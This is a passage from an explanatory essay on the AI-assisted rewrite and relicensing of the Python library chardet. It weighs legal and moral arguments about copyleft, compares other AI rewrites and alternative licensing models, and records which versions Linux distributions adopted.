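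Nearly all of the release survived, but Tanenbaum believes that without the lawsuit, BSD would have become the free UNIX system that people wanted, and Linux would not have had the chance to catch on. Antirez leaves out this episode, which suggests that a rewrite can be almost entirely clean and still lose users over a dispute about where its code came from.

### GNU and chardet compared

| | GNU tools | chardet 7.0 |
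|---|---|---|
| Access to the original | Contributors were not to consult UNIX source, though some may have remembered parts of it | Blanchard had maintained the old code for over a decade, and Claude had seen it in training and read several files |
| Who wrote the code | Stallman and many volunteers | Claude, under Blanchard's direction |
| Time | Years | Five days |
| Novelty | Often new internal designs, with some added features | New architecture, much faster and more accurate |
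| Name | A new name for the system, but familiar names for many commands | The same name and package listing |
| License | Proprietary to copyleft | LGPL to MIT, then 0BSD |

The time saved makes no difference to whether the code infringes, as antirez says. But it meant Blanchard didn't have to convince anyone else that the rewrite was worth their time, while GNU and Berkeley needed many volunteers who believed in the goal. Tanenbaum says that Coherent, a commercial UNIX clone, took two years, with three former students doing most of the work. GNU's kernel still wasn't ready in 1992, and Torvalds said he wouldn't have started Linux if it had been.

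In the third step of his argument, antirez also overlooks who owns the resulting code. People wrote GNU's tools, so there were copyright owners who could enforce the GPL, but most of chardet 7.0 probably has no copyright owner in the United States. If Stallman had used a coding agent in the same way, companies could have taken much of GNU's code and ignored its license. AI may therefore be better suited to moving software from copyleft to permissive terms than to repeating what GNU did.

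Both projects kept names from the software they reimplemented. GNU stands for "GNU's Not Unix", but its programmers kept command names such as *sort* and *grep* so that people's existing scripts would work. Blanchard kept chardet's function names for the same reason. He also kept the package's name, so his rewrite reached existing users as an update, whereas UNIX users got GNU's tools only if they, or someone who managed their computers, chose to install them.

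### Does the direction matter?

The programmer Hong Minhee accepts most of antirez's legal analysis but thinks GNU is a poor precedent for chardet. In *Is legal the same as legitimate*, Hong argues that people cheered for GNU because it replaced software that users couldn't freely study, change or share with a version that they could. In Hong's view, GNU's moral force came from expanding the commons, the stock of software that everyone may use and improve, and not from being legal.

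chardet went the other way, from copyleft to a permissive license. Hong writes that the rewrite "removes the fencing that protected the commons", because companies can now improve chardet and keep the improvements to themselves. Copyleft, on this view, doesn't restrict sharing but makes it reciprocal, which keeps the commons growing. Permissive licenses mostly benefit those with enough money and engineers to take the code and build on it privately.

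Hong wrote this when only Blanchard's first account was available, and believed Claude had worked from just the programming interface and the tests. That belief was mistaken, but the objection doesn't depend on it, since the license would have changed from LGPL to MIT however the code was written.

The objection would not work as a rule of copyright. A court can't allow people to reimplement proprietary programs but forbid them to reimplement copyleft ones simply because it prefers copyleft. If exposure to chardet's source made every later encoding detector a derivative work, exposure to UNIX would have made Minix one too, and AT&T could have used that rule against Tanenbaum. Free software developers have often relied on the freedom to reimplement, so they would lose a lot if courts narrowed it.

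But Hong's objection is about which lawful acts deserve approval and doesn't propose such a rule. Someone can consistently approve of one lawful act and dislike another, just as they can defend a newspaper's right to publish an article and still think it shouldn't have. The fourth step of antirez's argument therefore proves less than he wants. It shows that people who defended GNU's legal right to reimplement UNIX should also defend Blanchard's right to reimplement chardet, if he copied no protected expression, but not that they should approve of his doing so.

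Antirez does have a moral argument that Hong passes over. He thinks that software has advanced quickly partly because copyright doesn't cover ideas, and that this matters more than protecting individual owners. He also expects AI to help small groups compete with big companies, which could already afford to copy other people's systems. Neither point explains why a volunteer project should give up copyleft, though, and companies can use the same cheap tools to rewrite volunteers' code.

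Hong somewhat overstates the loss. Software under the MIT license is still free software, and chardet's users can study, change and share version 7.0 as they could version 6.0.0. The older versions remain available under the LGPL. Users have lost only the guarantee that other people's modified versions of the new code will also be free.

That guarantee can be valuable. Companies that adapted GNU's C compiler for their own processors and distributed the result had to release their changes, including some they might have preferred to keep secret. The benefit to chardet is harder to see. Blanchard made most of the recorded changes himself, closed programs could already use the library, and Hong gives no example of an improvement that chardet gained because of the LGPL. Losing the guarantee may matter more as a precedent than for chardet itself.

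Years before coding agents existed, volunteers started uutils, a rewrite of GNU's basic copyleft tools in the programming language Rust, under the permissive MIT license. Anyone who objects to chardet 7.0 only because it moved from a copyleft license to a permissive one should object to uutils too. But uutils follows a rule much like the one GNU once adopted for UNIX. Under the contributor guide in uutils' *coreutils 0.9.0*, contributors may not base changes on GNU's source code or even link to it, though they may consult versions under BSD or MIT licenses.

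## If the rewrite is legal, is it also legitimate?

Hong's objection to the GNU comparison is part of a wider complaint that people have answered a moral question with a legal argument. In a post introducing the essay, Hong wrote that the defenders' legal arguments "might be correct" but weren't the point. Even if Blanchard was free to put version 7.0.0 under the MIT license, he may still have treated chardet's other contributors unfairly.

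### A floor and a promise

Hong argues that the law only sets a minimum, and that meeting it doesn't make an act right. A company can lawfully avoid taxes in ways most people consider antisocial. A drug company can legally acquire a patent on an old medicine and raise the price a hundredfold. Hong goes slightly too far in calling legality a necessary condition for right conduct, since people sometimes break unjust laws for good reasons, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on that claim.

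In Hong's view, the LGPL was also a promise among everyone who worked on chardet that anyone who built on the library would share the result on the same terms. Contributors could give their work to strangers because they trusted one another to keep that promise. Even if a court found that 7.0.0 was a new work, Hong thinks Blanchard would still have betrayed that trust.

The promise rests on a general principle that people who take from a commons owe something back to it. Hong thinks they owe the same whether a rewrite takes five years or five days. Hong also thinks copyleft isn't obsolete now that code is easy to produce, because the purpose of copyleft was to protect users' freedom. The difficulty of rewriting a program used to discourage people from escaping its license. Agents have removed most of that difficulty, so Hong concludes that copyleft has become more necessary.

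Few people would deny that a lawful act can be wrong, but Hong's argument also needs an unwritten promise that chardet itself would stay under copyleft, and that is harder to establish. The LGPL's conditions apply to modified versions of the library, so if 7.0.0 is independent, Blanchard kept to the written terms. Some contributors may have believed there was such a promise, and Pilgrim's post suggests that he did. But Hong doesn't quote anyone who contributed because of the LGPL, and Blanchard had talked publicly since 2014 about changing the license. Blanchard had also made far more of the recorded changes than anyone else, so much of the work the promise would have protected was his own.

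The general principle gives Hong a better case because it doesn't depend on what anyone promised. Version 7.0.0 drew on many things that other people had helped build and that copyright mostly doesn't cover, including the programming interface, years of bug reports and a name that developers trusted. But Blanchard can meet this kind of obligation in several ways, and a faster, more accurate detector that anyone may use for free is a substantial contribution in return. To insist that he meet it by using the LGPL, Hong has to rely on the promise again.

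Whether copyleft is more necessary than before depends partly on what happens to proprietary software. Corbet notes that if copyleft's deeper aim is a world without copyright, its demise might, ironically, help to bring that about. If anyone could easily replace any program, users would have less need for a license that guarantees them the source code. For now, though, a coding agent can read copyleft code and usually can't read proprietary code, so copyleft projects are easier to replace. This supports Hong's argument, but it also means that a copyleft license protects a project less than it used to.

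Some developers have reached Hong's conclusion anyway. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reports that Asahi Linux, a project for running Linux on Macs with Apple processors, is dropping the MIT license after spotting what the headline calls "LLM-assisted license laundering".

### Ronacher's new ship

Ronacher (2026), in *AI And The Ship of Theseus*, welcomes what Hong deplores. The title refers to an ancient puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after people have replaced all its planks one by one. Ronacher finds chardet a clearer case. If a programmer throws away all the code and starts from scratch, "it's a new ship", even if it behaves like the old one and has the same name.

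Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, calls himself "a very biased person" because he had wanted chardet under a non-GPL license for years. He has also started rewriting readline, a GNU library for editing typed commands, because it is under the GPL.

He believes that society is better off when people share, and that the GPL hinders sharing by restricting what people can do with code. He wants as little license enforcement as possible. He also points out that the same tools could bring abandoned proprietary programs back as open source, so copyleft authors would not be the only ones to lose control of their work.

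Hong replies that the GPL only sets a condition on sharing. Anyone may change a GPL program privately and keep the changes secret, and the obligation to publish source code begins only when they distribute the result. (Hong adds that it also begins when they offer the program as a network service, but only the AGPL has that rule.)

Ronacher measures sharing by how much each recipient may do with the code, and by that measure the MIT license is clearly more generous. Hong measures it by how much code stays open as people build on it. Copyleft does better by Hong's measure if companies would otherwise keep their improvements private, but worse if it makes them avoid the code, as the maintainers of requests eventually did with chardet. Neither writer offers evidence about which happens more often.

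Ronacher's argument that the rewrite is a new ship doesn't answer Hong's objection either, because the builders of a new ship can still owe something to the people who built the old one. Ronacher acknowledges "an obvious moral question" but says it isn't necessarily what interests him. He concedes that it probably doesn't feel great to have an AI rewrite your work and your authorship "eradicated".

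Hong is suspicious of Ronacher and antirez because both are prominent developers who gain when rewriting is easy, while less prominent contributors lose the protection of their license. That is a good reason to check their arguments carefully, but it doesn't refute them. Hong's description also fits Blanchard poorly, since he was the main contributor to the project he relicensed.

### What happened between Vercel and Cloudflare?

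Ronacher and Hong both discuss a pair of AI rewrites by rival hosting companies, Vercel and Cloudflare, and draw different lessons from them.

Vercel's came first. Malte Ubl, the company's chief technology officer, announced a "holiday project" called just-bash, a new version of Bash that AI agents can use as a tool. Bash is the GNU project's shell, which runs the commands a user types, and it is under the GPL. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote essentially all of just-bash, and Ubl admitted that he hadn't read all the code. He tested it with a compatibility suite from Oils, a different shell. Hong's account implies that Vercel chose the MIT license, but the project's documentation, *just-bash*, gives the Apache License 2.0. Both are permissive, so the difference doesn't affect Hong's point.

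In February 2026, Cloudflare also used AI to reimplement Next.js, a framework for building websites that Vercel develops under the MIT license. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner says he directed Claude through more than 800 sessions for a total of about $1,100. The result, vinext, covered 94% of the Next.js programming interface. Faulkner credits much of the success to the framework's documentation and thorough tests. Cloudflare copied some of those tests, with attribution, and used them as a specification it could check automatically.

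Cloudflare had a commercial motive. Gergely explains in *The Pulse* that Next.js outputs an undocumented format that runs best on Vercel's service, which encourages developers to become Vercel customers. vinext replaces the tool that produces this format with a standard one, so the resulting websites run easily on Cloudflare.

Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, responded on social media that his company had found seven security flaws, two of them critical, in Cloudflare's "vibe-coded framework", and offered to help.

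Ronacher writes that Vercel "happily" reimplemented Bash and then "got visibly upset" when Cloudflare reimplemented Next.js, and takes this as a sign that people aren't ready for software to be so easy to rewrite. Hong is harsher, attributing Vercel's reaction to competition and territory because Cloudflare had broken no license. In Hong's view, people who prefer permissive licenses celebrate when a rewrite frees code from the GPL, but object when a competitor rewrites their own code. Hong also criticizes Ronacher for noticing this contradiction but keeping his original conclusion.

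The episode is weak evidence for such a general claim. Rauch's post was about security, not copying. Gergely considers the criticism fair because Cloudflare had boasted of customers running vinext in production, although the example it gave was a beta site. Neither Ronacher nor Hong quotes anyone at Vercel saying that rewriting Next.js was wrong. If Vercel did apply a double standard, the fault lies with Vercel, not with permissive licenses.

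The two rewrites are more useful as a test of Hong's principle. Cloudflare took a great deal from Next.js, including an interface and tests that Vercel's developers had spent years on. If people who take from a commons owe something back, Cloudflare did, even though the MIT license requires little more than a notice. It arguably met that obligation by publishing vinext as open source. By the same standard, Blanchard has met his, since he published his entire rewrite after maintaining the original for twelve years.

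### What the Free Software Foundation objects to

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which Stallman founded and which publishes the GPL and LGPL, has a stricter standard. Hong quotes its executive director, Zoë Kooyman, as saying that refusing others the rights you received as a user is "highly antisocial, no matter what method you use". By this standard, it wouldn't matter whether Claude or Blanchard wrote the new code.

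The charge fits a company that puts a modified chardet into a closed product better than it fits Blanchard. He passed on the rights he had received and dropped only the guarantee that modified versions would carry them too. The FSF still has reason to object, because dropping that guarantee lets others refuse users those rights, which copyleft exists to prevent.

According to *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026), the FSF made a similar demand of Claude's developer, urging Anthropic and other companies to give users their models, training configurations and source code. The FSF was concerned that Anthropic's training data included *Free as in Freedom*, a book about Stallman whose license requires derivative works to stay free. Anthropic also trained Claude on chardet and sells access to Claude. If Hong's principle applies to Blanchard, it applies at least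 as strongly to Anthropic.

The Software Freedom Conservancy is more accepting of AI tools. Its *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* warns against jumping to the conclusion that they are "copyright-washing-machines that ruin copyleft". It considers them an acceptable compromise when they can greatly speed up work on free software. But it also recommends using a copyleft license for the results and points out that nothing prevents this. Blanchard could have followed this advice, although the LGPL would have had little legal force over any code that nobody owns.

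### What Blanchard's defenders can say

Blanchard's years of unpaid work are the most sympathetic part of his defense. He owed nobody another release, and a volunteer has a strong claim to decide what to work on and how. It is less clear that his work entitled him to decide for Pilgrim and the other contributors, who were volunteers too.

Users have also gained a much better detector, though most would have gained just as much under the LGPL. The license change mainly benefits people whom the LGPL had kept from using chardet, such as Apache projects and developers who pack a whole program into a single file. Ronacher would count that as more sharing.

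Anyone who wants copyleft can keep using version 6.0.0, so in that sense the rewrite has taken nothing from the commons. A packager for Fedora, a Linux distribution, wrote that Fedora could stay on that version "for quite a while". But the inertia that led Blanchard to keep the name now favors the new version, because most people will install whatever the latest chardet is. Those who want the LGPL code have to choose it deliberately, and someone has to keep fixing its bugs.

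Blanchard also answers critics who call the rewrite "a recipe for legal theft". He considers their concern legitimate but says that AI only made an existing legal mechanism cheap enough for individual maintainers, when previously only corporations with huge budgets could use it. If Blanchard is right, copyleft never fully protected projects from the richest companies, which could always have paid for a clean room. It mainly stopped people who couldn't afford one, until AI lowered the price.

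### Could social pressure replace enforcement?

One way to protect copyleft would be to extend copyright to what a program does, so that even an independent rewrite would need the owner's permission. Weinberg opposes this, and it could also harm software freedom, because proprietary companies would be able to block rewrites of their programs too.

For example, Gingerich (2026), in *My Keynote at SeaGL and LLM-gen-AI-assisted Reverse Engineering*, describes a growing number of people who have gained access to their own devices after manufacturers tried to stop them from installing modified software. AI comes up in nearly all the reports. Hong approves of change in this direction, from closed systems toward user freedom, and broader copyright could give manufacturers another way to block it.

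Weinberg looks instead to open-source hardware, where copyright doesn't cover many of the functional parts of a design. A hardware license therefore often can't bind people who copy a design, but the community has still functioned for over a decade. Its members generally respect a license as a signal of what the designer wants, and those who violate its spirit face disapproval. Lawsuits over open-source software are also extremely rare. Weinberg thinks AI rewriting may reveal how much of software licensing's power comes from the law and how much from social pressure.

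Hong has some sympathy with this view, noting that people chose the GPL without a guarantee that courts would enforce it. But the chardet case is discouraging, because Blanchard faced heavy and sometimes vicious criticism and still didn't restore the LGPL. Such criticism may deter other maintainers from changing a license, but it may also deter people from becoming maintainers.

### A copyleft for specifications and tests

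Hong, who previously argued for a "training copyleft", also proposes a new legal tool, a copyleft for specifications that would cover a project's tests and the description of its programming interface. Hong reasons that if an agent can generate the source code from a specification, the specification contains the project's essential intellectual content. Hong sees this as the next step in a series that runs from version 2 of the GPL to version 3 and the AGPL. In Hong's account, a community each time first decided that a new practice was wrong and then looked for a legal way to stop it.

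Hong uses chardet as the main example, but mistakenly believed that Claude worked from only the interface and the tests. Claude also read source files already covered by the LGPL, and even that probably doesn't make the license apply to the new version. Adding a license for the tests would not have changed the outcome.

Hong doesn't draft any terms, but copyright could support only a small part of the idea. Copyright can protect the text of a specification and the code of a test suite, so a license can set conditions for copying them. If the Next.js tests had been under the GPL, Cloudflare would have had to keep its copies under the GPL. But a framework that passes the tests doesn't contain them, so the license could cover the framework only by controlling the behavior that the tests check, and copyright doesn't cover behavior. *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), a guide from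 FSFE, a European organization separate from the FSF, has a section headed "Copyright only applies to implementation".

In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the US Supreme Court held that the copyright in Selden's book explaining a bookkeeping system prevented people from copying the explanation but not from using the system. A software specification is much like Selden's book, and an agent that writes a program from it is using the system it describes.

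Hong's proposal may have its strongest legal basis in an interface's function names and parameters, which copyright may cover. But the fair use ruling in *Google v. Oracle* would make it hard to stop people from reusing them. A stricter rule would also have endangered GNU, which kept the names of UNIX commands.

Developers could often avoid a specification copyleft. Ubl tested just-bash with the suite from Oils, so such a license on GNU's own Bash tests would not have affected him. Anyone can also run a program, observe what it does and write new tests from the results.

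A contract could impose conditions that copyright can't. A project could give its tests only to people who agree to release anything they build with the tests under a copyleft license. But the project would have to stop publishing the tests openly, and the agreement wouldn't bind anyone who hadn't accepted it. In the European Union, contract terms can't take away a lawful user's right to observe and test a program to work out its principles. A test suite is also a program, so the condition would conflict with the FSF's definition of free software, which includes the freedom to run a program for any purpose.

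Some projects rely on secrecy instead. Gergely cites SQLite, a database whose developers publish its core tests but sell access to the most thorough suite. This makes SQLite harder to clone, but it also keeps valuable work out of the commons that Hong wants to protect.

A specification copyleft might still be useful as the kind of signal Weinberg describes. It would let contributors state in advance that they don't want anyone to use their tests and documentation to replace the project under a permissive license. A maintainer could lawfully ignore the request, but nobody would have to guess what the contributors had agreed to. chardet's contributors had only the LGPL, which doesn't mention independent rewrites.

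## Will cheap AI rewriting end software licensing?

Hong's new license would be of little use if Bruce Perens is right about the future of software. Perens was reassuring about the legal risk of using chardet, but he is alarmed about the software business. Hong quotes him as saying, "The entire economics of software development are dead, gone, over, kaput!"

The alarm covers proprietary licenses as well as copyleft, because both give owners bargaining power when users aren't allowed to copy a program without permission and can't afford to write their own. That power lets a company charge for its program and a copyleft developer require people to share their changes. If an agent can clone a working program cheaply, copyright still stops people from copying the code, but they no longer need to. Glyn Moody concludes in Techdirt's *Can Agentic AI Coding Tools Finally End Copyright For Software*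 that AI makes copyright "irrelevant for software", since what matters about a program is what it does.

Perens and Moody are probably right that cheap AI rewriting will weaken software licensing, but they overstate the effect. Writing the code is only one of the costs of replacing a program, and even when it falls to almost nothing, the others still limit how many users will leave.

### Comply or rewrite

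Hatta (2026) argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that copyleft worked because rewriting a large program cost more than obeying its license. Replacing GNU's C compiler, the Linux kernel or readline would once have taken skilled engineers years. Hatta expects small libraries to lose this protection first and only the largest systems to keep it.

The same comparison applies to proprietary software, with a fee in place of copyleft's conditions. Rewriting is cheaper when

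W + V + M + R < L

W is the cost of writing the replacement, V is the cost of checking that it works, and M is the cost of maintaining it for as long as the company needs it. R is the expected loss from failures and legal disputes. L is the cost of staying with the original over the same period, including fees, paperwork and the value of any code the company would have to publish. Some of that cost is routine. For example, Sentry's *Fair Source Software in the AI Age* mentions that Sentry has an extensive internal policy on licenses and uses an outside service to help it comply with them.

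The invented figures below illustrate the comparison for a company that wants to replace a medium-sized copyleft library and use the replacement for five years. The expected loss assumes a 10% chance of a $200,000 problem.

| Cost over five years (illustrative) | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Writing (W) | $300,000 | $2,000 |
| Checking (V) | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Maintenance (M) | $50,000 | $50,000 |
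| Expected losses (R) | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $400,000 | $102,000 |

If complying with the license costs $80,000, the company should still comply, even though the agent has cut the cost of writing the code by more than 99%. If complying costs $150,000, the company should now rewrite the program, which it would not have done before. A vendor selling a similar program under a proprietary license could charge this customer up to about $20,000 a year before the customer had a reason to leave, down from $80,000.

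Agents can also check and maintain code. If they halved both costs, the total would fall to $62,000 and rewriting would cost less than complying. How far Perens's prediction comes true therefore depends more on how much checking and maintenance people can safely leave to agents than on how fast agents write code. The engineer Charity Majors, quoted in Willison (2026), says that code became "disposable and regenerable, practically overnight" in 2025. The quotation comes from an essay titled *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*, which fits the table, since checking and maintenance make up most of the remaining cost.

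Companies can also share the cost of a rewrite. Two companies that split the writing, checking and maintenance but each bore their own risk would pay $61,000 apiece. If one of them published the result under a permissive license, everyone else could use it for little more than the cost of checking it. The requests project replaced chardet in 2021 without any help from AI, because someone had already written charset-normalizer. A copyleft library can therefore lose many users even if rewriting it alone would be too expensive for nearly all of them.

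A rewrite also costs a maintainer less, because they will be looking after the library anyway. Without the extra maintenance, the total in the example is $52,000. Copyleft projects may be at greater risk from their own maintainers than from outside companies, and chardet's rewrite came from its maintainer.

In a message to the Linux kernel mailing list, James Bottomley (2026) argued that a language model can't prove its rewrite is separate from the original without re-creating a clean room, which becomes prohibitively expensive as programs get more complex. Steven Rostedt suggested having one bot read the old code and write prompts for a second bot, and Bottomley agreed that courts would accept this as a clean room. Hu and colleagues have since automated a similar arrangement, so the separation may cost less than Bottomley expected. However, this arrangement wouldn't show that the second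 bot had never seen the original in training.

### What rewriting doesn't copy

Blanchard explained why he rewrote chardet in a podcast interview with two former colleagues, elvex's *He rewrote chardet with Claude. The internet blew up. Here's his take* (2026). He wanted chardet in the standard library partly so that more people would be responsible for supporting it. Writing the new detector with Claude took five days, but it did not bring in another maintainer.

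Claude also could not have given an outsider chardet's name, or the trust that ShiftMag considers the source of the package's value. Anyone with a coding agent could have written a fast new detector in March, but only someone who controlled the PyPI listing could release it to chardet's users as an update. That control doesn't depend on copyright, and making code easier to write doesn't weaken it.

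A rewrite can lose some of users' trust even if it keeps the old name. Audrey Feldroy, who maintains the project-template tool Cookiecutter, was eager to try version 7.0.0. But the license dispute meant that updating a dependency was no longer as easy as changing a version number, Feldroy (2026) writes in *Cookiecutter, Chardet, and the Cascade*.

A company that rewrites a copyleft library to escape its license has to keep writing its own security fixes. It can't copy the original project's later fixes, because those are under the same license. For each one, it has to check whether its own code has the same flaw and, if so, repair it. An AI agent can do much of this, but someone has to keep the agent running for years and take responsibility for the result.

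Data and tests can be harder to replace than code. Blanchard says in the interview that chardet's test files accumulated as users reported pages on which the detector failed. Claude could use these files from the start. Without them, Blanchard would have found it much harder to show that the new detector was better than the old one.

A company can keep its data and tests private, as SQLite's developers do with their most thorough tests. Most open-source projects publish everything, so this protection favors proprietary software. Perens's claim therefore seems more accurate for copyleft libraries than for, say, a mapping service with years of private data. Blanchard, who agrees with Perens, makes a similar distinction. He thinks someone can now clone a startup's first simple product in ten minutes, and that a software service must be deeply embedded in its customers' work to survive.

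One Techdirt reader thinks agents will struggle for a different reason, which is that few programmers write good specifications. In their view, people could replace a simple command such as *cat* but not a mail server like Postfix, whose published protocols have gaps and conflicts. But an agent can run the existing program whenever the specification is unclear, and Claude learned some of chardet's behavior that way. This is harder when the program runs only on its owner's servers and the agent can see only the replies.

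Support and legal responsibility can't be cloned either. Moody expects vendors to keep selling both, because businesses want someone to sue when things go wrong, but says neither is relevant to open source. Perens disagrees and has spent several years designing a way for open-source developers to sell both.

### Perens's alternative

Long before the chardet rewrite, Perens thought open-source licensing was failing. In the abstract of his talk *What comes after Open Source?* (2020), he wrote that the movement had created its own "extractive industries", in which income and control went to those who exploited developers. In a later keynote, reported in ITPro's *Bruce Perens*, he said that vendors sold a third of paid-for Linux systems on terms that circumvented the GPL. He blamed an imbalance of power between companies and developers and did not mention AI.

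Perens calls his proposed successor Post Open. FOSS Force's *Is Bruce Perens' Post Open License Necessary?* dates the first draft of its license to March 2024. Perens (2024) announced the project on a mailing list the next month, where he admitted to the "hubris" of the attempt and described the license as a crayon draft not written by a lawyer.

Perens explained the plan later that year in an interview with Slashdot. Individuals and small businesses would use the software for free. Organizations with more than $5 million in annual revenue would pay a fee that rises with their revenue but never exceeds 1% of it. These organizations would tell an outside accountant which software they use, and Post Open would see only totals. Post Open would then divide the money among developers according to how much paying companies used each program and who had contributed to it. A draft operating agreement,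 Post Open (2025), lets contributors direct their share to someone else, such as an employer or a charity.

In return, companies would get support, maintainers who stay, help with new regulations, and a secure record of how software got from the developer to the user. Perens thinks they need these more than free code. He calls the current arrangement "the world's largest corporate welfare system" because rich companies get the code for free and then pay intermediaries for everything else.

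A reader asked whether AI could make the plan redundant. Perens answered "Yes" and said the license already forbade using the software to train AI. He believes he can enforce this because the license is a contract as well as a copyright permission. But a ban on training wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from reading the code while it writes a replacement, and the contract can't bind someone who works from public documentation and never agrees to it.

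The fee could also cost a company more than rewriting the software it uses. A company with $100 million in revenue that paid the full 1% would spend $5 million over five years, enough for 49 of the rewrites in the example. The fee would cover every Post Open program, so it might still be a good deal for a company that used hundreds. In 2024, before agents made rewriting much cheaper, one Slashdot reader objected that most businesses would get far less than 1% of their revenue in value and would waste effort recreating existing software.

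Payment by contribution could also let a developer collect a larger share by having an agent rewrite other people's modules. Perens plans to use git records to identify contributors, and git attributes all of chardet 7.0.0 to Blanchard. Perens expects abuses and says the system will have to deal with them. Post Open would be safer if companies paid mainly for the support and the record of origin, which they can't get from a coding agent.

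### Can reproducible builds replace copyleft?

Hatta also thinks that proof of where software came from will become more valuable as code gets cheaper. One form of proof is a reproducible build, in which anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets the same binary, the file that computers run. Users can then check that nobody tampered with the binary they received. Hatta wants to extend this to AI models, so that outsiders could repeat the training and get identical weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior. This is difficult because small differences in hardware and timing can change the result, but Hatta cites researchers who exactly reproduced seven deep-learning models.

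In Hatta's view, the core of copyleft was always the guarantee that a program's source code matched its binary, not the requirement to share changes. Reproducible builds can provide that guarantee without relying on copyright.

But a program under the MIT license can also have a binary that matches its source. Chardet 7 could be reproducible and still let companies keep their modified versions secret, which is what Hong objects to. Reproducible builds also don't require anyone to publish source code, so customers or governments would have to insist on it.

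Reproducible builds could replace copyleft as a way to let users inspect what they run, but not as a way to keep improvements public. They would also rule out Moody's idea of an "Open Source 2.0" in which people contribute prompts instead of code. The Luxembourg experiment showed that the same prompt can produce very different code each time, so users could not reliably rebuild the same program from a project that stored only its prompts.

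### More freedom or more secrecy?

Stefano Maffulli, who led the Open Source Initiative when it defined open-source AI, is much more hopeful. His "second liberation" argument, as Hatta describes it, is that AI lets people use in practice the freedom that copyleft gave them formally. The GPL gave everyone permission to change software, but most people lacked the skill and depended on expert programmers. Now someone who can't program can ask an agent to update an abandoned library in an afternoon.

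He cites chardet as an example, though it isn't a very good one, because Blanchard is a professional programmer. Blanchard tells a story in the interview that fits better. Stallman started the free software movement after he couldn't get the code he needed to fix a printer. With a coding agent, a user in that position might be able to write a new driver without the manufacturer's help.

Hatta objects that users who rely on a company's AI service have only traded one dependence for another, since the company can change the model, withdraw it or record their code. Maffulli concedes that open-source AI would be much better. Models that people can run on their own computers would remove most of that dependence, although Hatta points out that users still couldn't check how the models were trained.

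Asay expects that if much AI-written code has no copyright, companies will protect their software with trade secrets and patents instead, and less of it will be public. Patents would be effective against AI rewriting because they cover methods, so even a programmer who has never seen the original can infringe one. Secrecy is also easy for a company that runs its software on its own servers. Neither option suits volunteers, who rarely have money for patents and can't keep code secret while inviting strangers to work on it.

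Asay adds that AI companies would suffer too, because models need a steady supply of code that people have written and selected, and may get worse without it. This part of the forecast is less convincing, because AI companies can run and test the code their models generate and discard much of the bad code before training on the rest.

Corbet's suggestion that copyleft's real goal might be the end of copyright has some history behind it. In a talk reported by LWN, Richard Fontana said that programmers had shared code freely until it became clear in the late 1970s that copyright applied to software, and that copyleft was a response to this. Eben Moglen, a lawyer who worked with Stallman on the GPL, said in the Software Freedom Law Center's *Whither (Not Wither) Copyleft* that "we never were copyright maximalists".

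But without copyright, companies would still have no duty to publish source code. People could legally copy any program they got hold of, but they might not be able to read or change it. Ending copyright would give users the freedoms copyleft is meant to protect only if Maffulli is right about what agents can do for them.

### Checking the forecasts

Most of these forecasts have no dates, but people could test them over the next few years.

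| Forecast | Evidence to collect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Perens: the economics of software are finished | Prices and renewal rates for proprietary programs with good clones | Prices hold up for several years |
| Hatta: copyleft fails one library at a time | Size, date and later history of permissive rewrites | Few users switch, or the rewrites go unmaintained |
| Maffulli: AI makes software freedom practical | Changes and revivals of old projects by people who can't program | Nearly all changes still come from programmers |
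| Asay: companies turn to secrecy and patents | Repositories that companies close, software patent applications, trade secret lawsuits | Companies keep publishing as much useful code as before |

The amount of public code would be a misleading test of Asay's forecast. eordano cites a GitHub executive's figure of a billion commits, but AI agents can raise that number while companies keep their most valuable programs private. A better test would be to follow a fixed group of companies and see which of their projects stay open.

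Corbet also expected many more people to strip licenses this way if chardet's change stood, and he thought courts would eventually reach conflicting decisions.

Developers also rewrite programs to make them faster or to compete, so a count of rewrites won't show by itself that people are escaping licenses. Cloudflare, for example, rewrote Next.js, which was already under the MIT license. A fairer test would compare how often developers replace copyleft programs and permissive ones of similar size and popularity. If they replace both equally often, the license probably isn't the main reason.

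## What did the projects that use chardet do?

Hatta's forecast that copyleft will fail one library at a time depends on users switching to the permissive rewrites. Whether chardet's users have switched has depended largely on how they install it. Anyone who installs it from PyPI with a recent version of Python gets version 7 unless they ask for an older one. In Linux distributions, a packager has to choose to adopt each new version, and Fedora and Debian were still shipping LGPL versions months after the rewrite. Most other projects that considered the change also waited.

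### Fedora's answer

On 5 March 2026, Beasley, who packages chardet for Fedora, asked the distribution's legal mailing list what to do about the new license (Beasley, 2026). Beasley had contributed to chardet twice before, both times to correct details of its LGPL licensing. Beasley wrote that Fedora could wait but would probably face more and more cases like this one.

Richard Fontana replied the same day that Fedora typically does not "second-guess upstream relicensing acts", meaning license changes by the projects whose software it packages, although there had been notable exceptions. He added the next day that Fedora would probably be warier of a fork with a new license. By that standard, chardet's change looked more ordinary because the project kept its name and maintainer, though that decision had angered many of Blanchard's critics. Fontana also said that Red Hat faced the same question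 outside Fedora and would probably want a consistent approach.

On 19 March, after looking more closely, he wrote that nothing had persuaded him that 7.0.0 was a copy or derivative work of the LGPL versions. He was more doubtful about putting the MIT license on code that perhaps nobody owned. He thought projects like this needed an easy way to say which license they wanted for later human contributions.

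The discussion ended without a formal ruling. Fontana had found no legal reason to reject version 7, but Fedora still hadn't adopted it six months later. Fedora's *python3-chardet*, the distribution's page for the package, listed 6.0.0 in September for Fedora 44, Fedora 45 and the development version. The build number was 6 for Fedora 45 and 1 for Fedora 44, so Fedora had rebuilt the package several times without moving to version 7. Either legal caution or a lack of demand may explain this.

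### Debian, Ubuntu and OpenEmbedded

The table shows the latest known version in each distribution.

| Distribution | chardet version | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Fedora 44, 45 and development | 6.0.0 | September 2026 |
| Fedora 43 | 5.2.0 | September 2026 |
| Debian testing and unstable | 5.2.0 | August 2026 |
| Ubuntu | 5.2.0 | February 2026 |
| OpenEmbedded, spring release | 6.0 | April 2026 |

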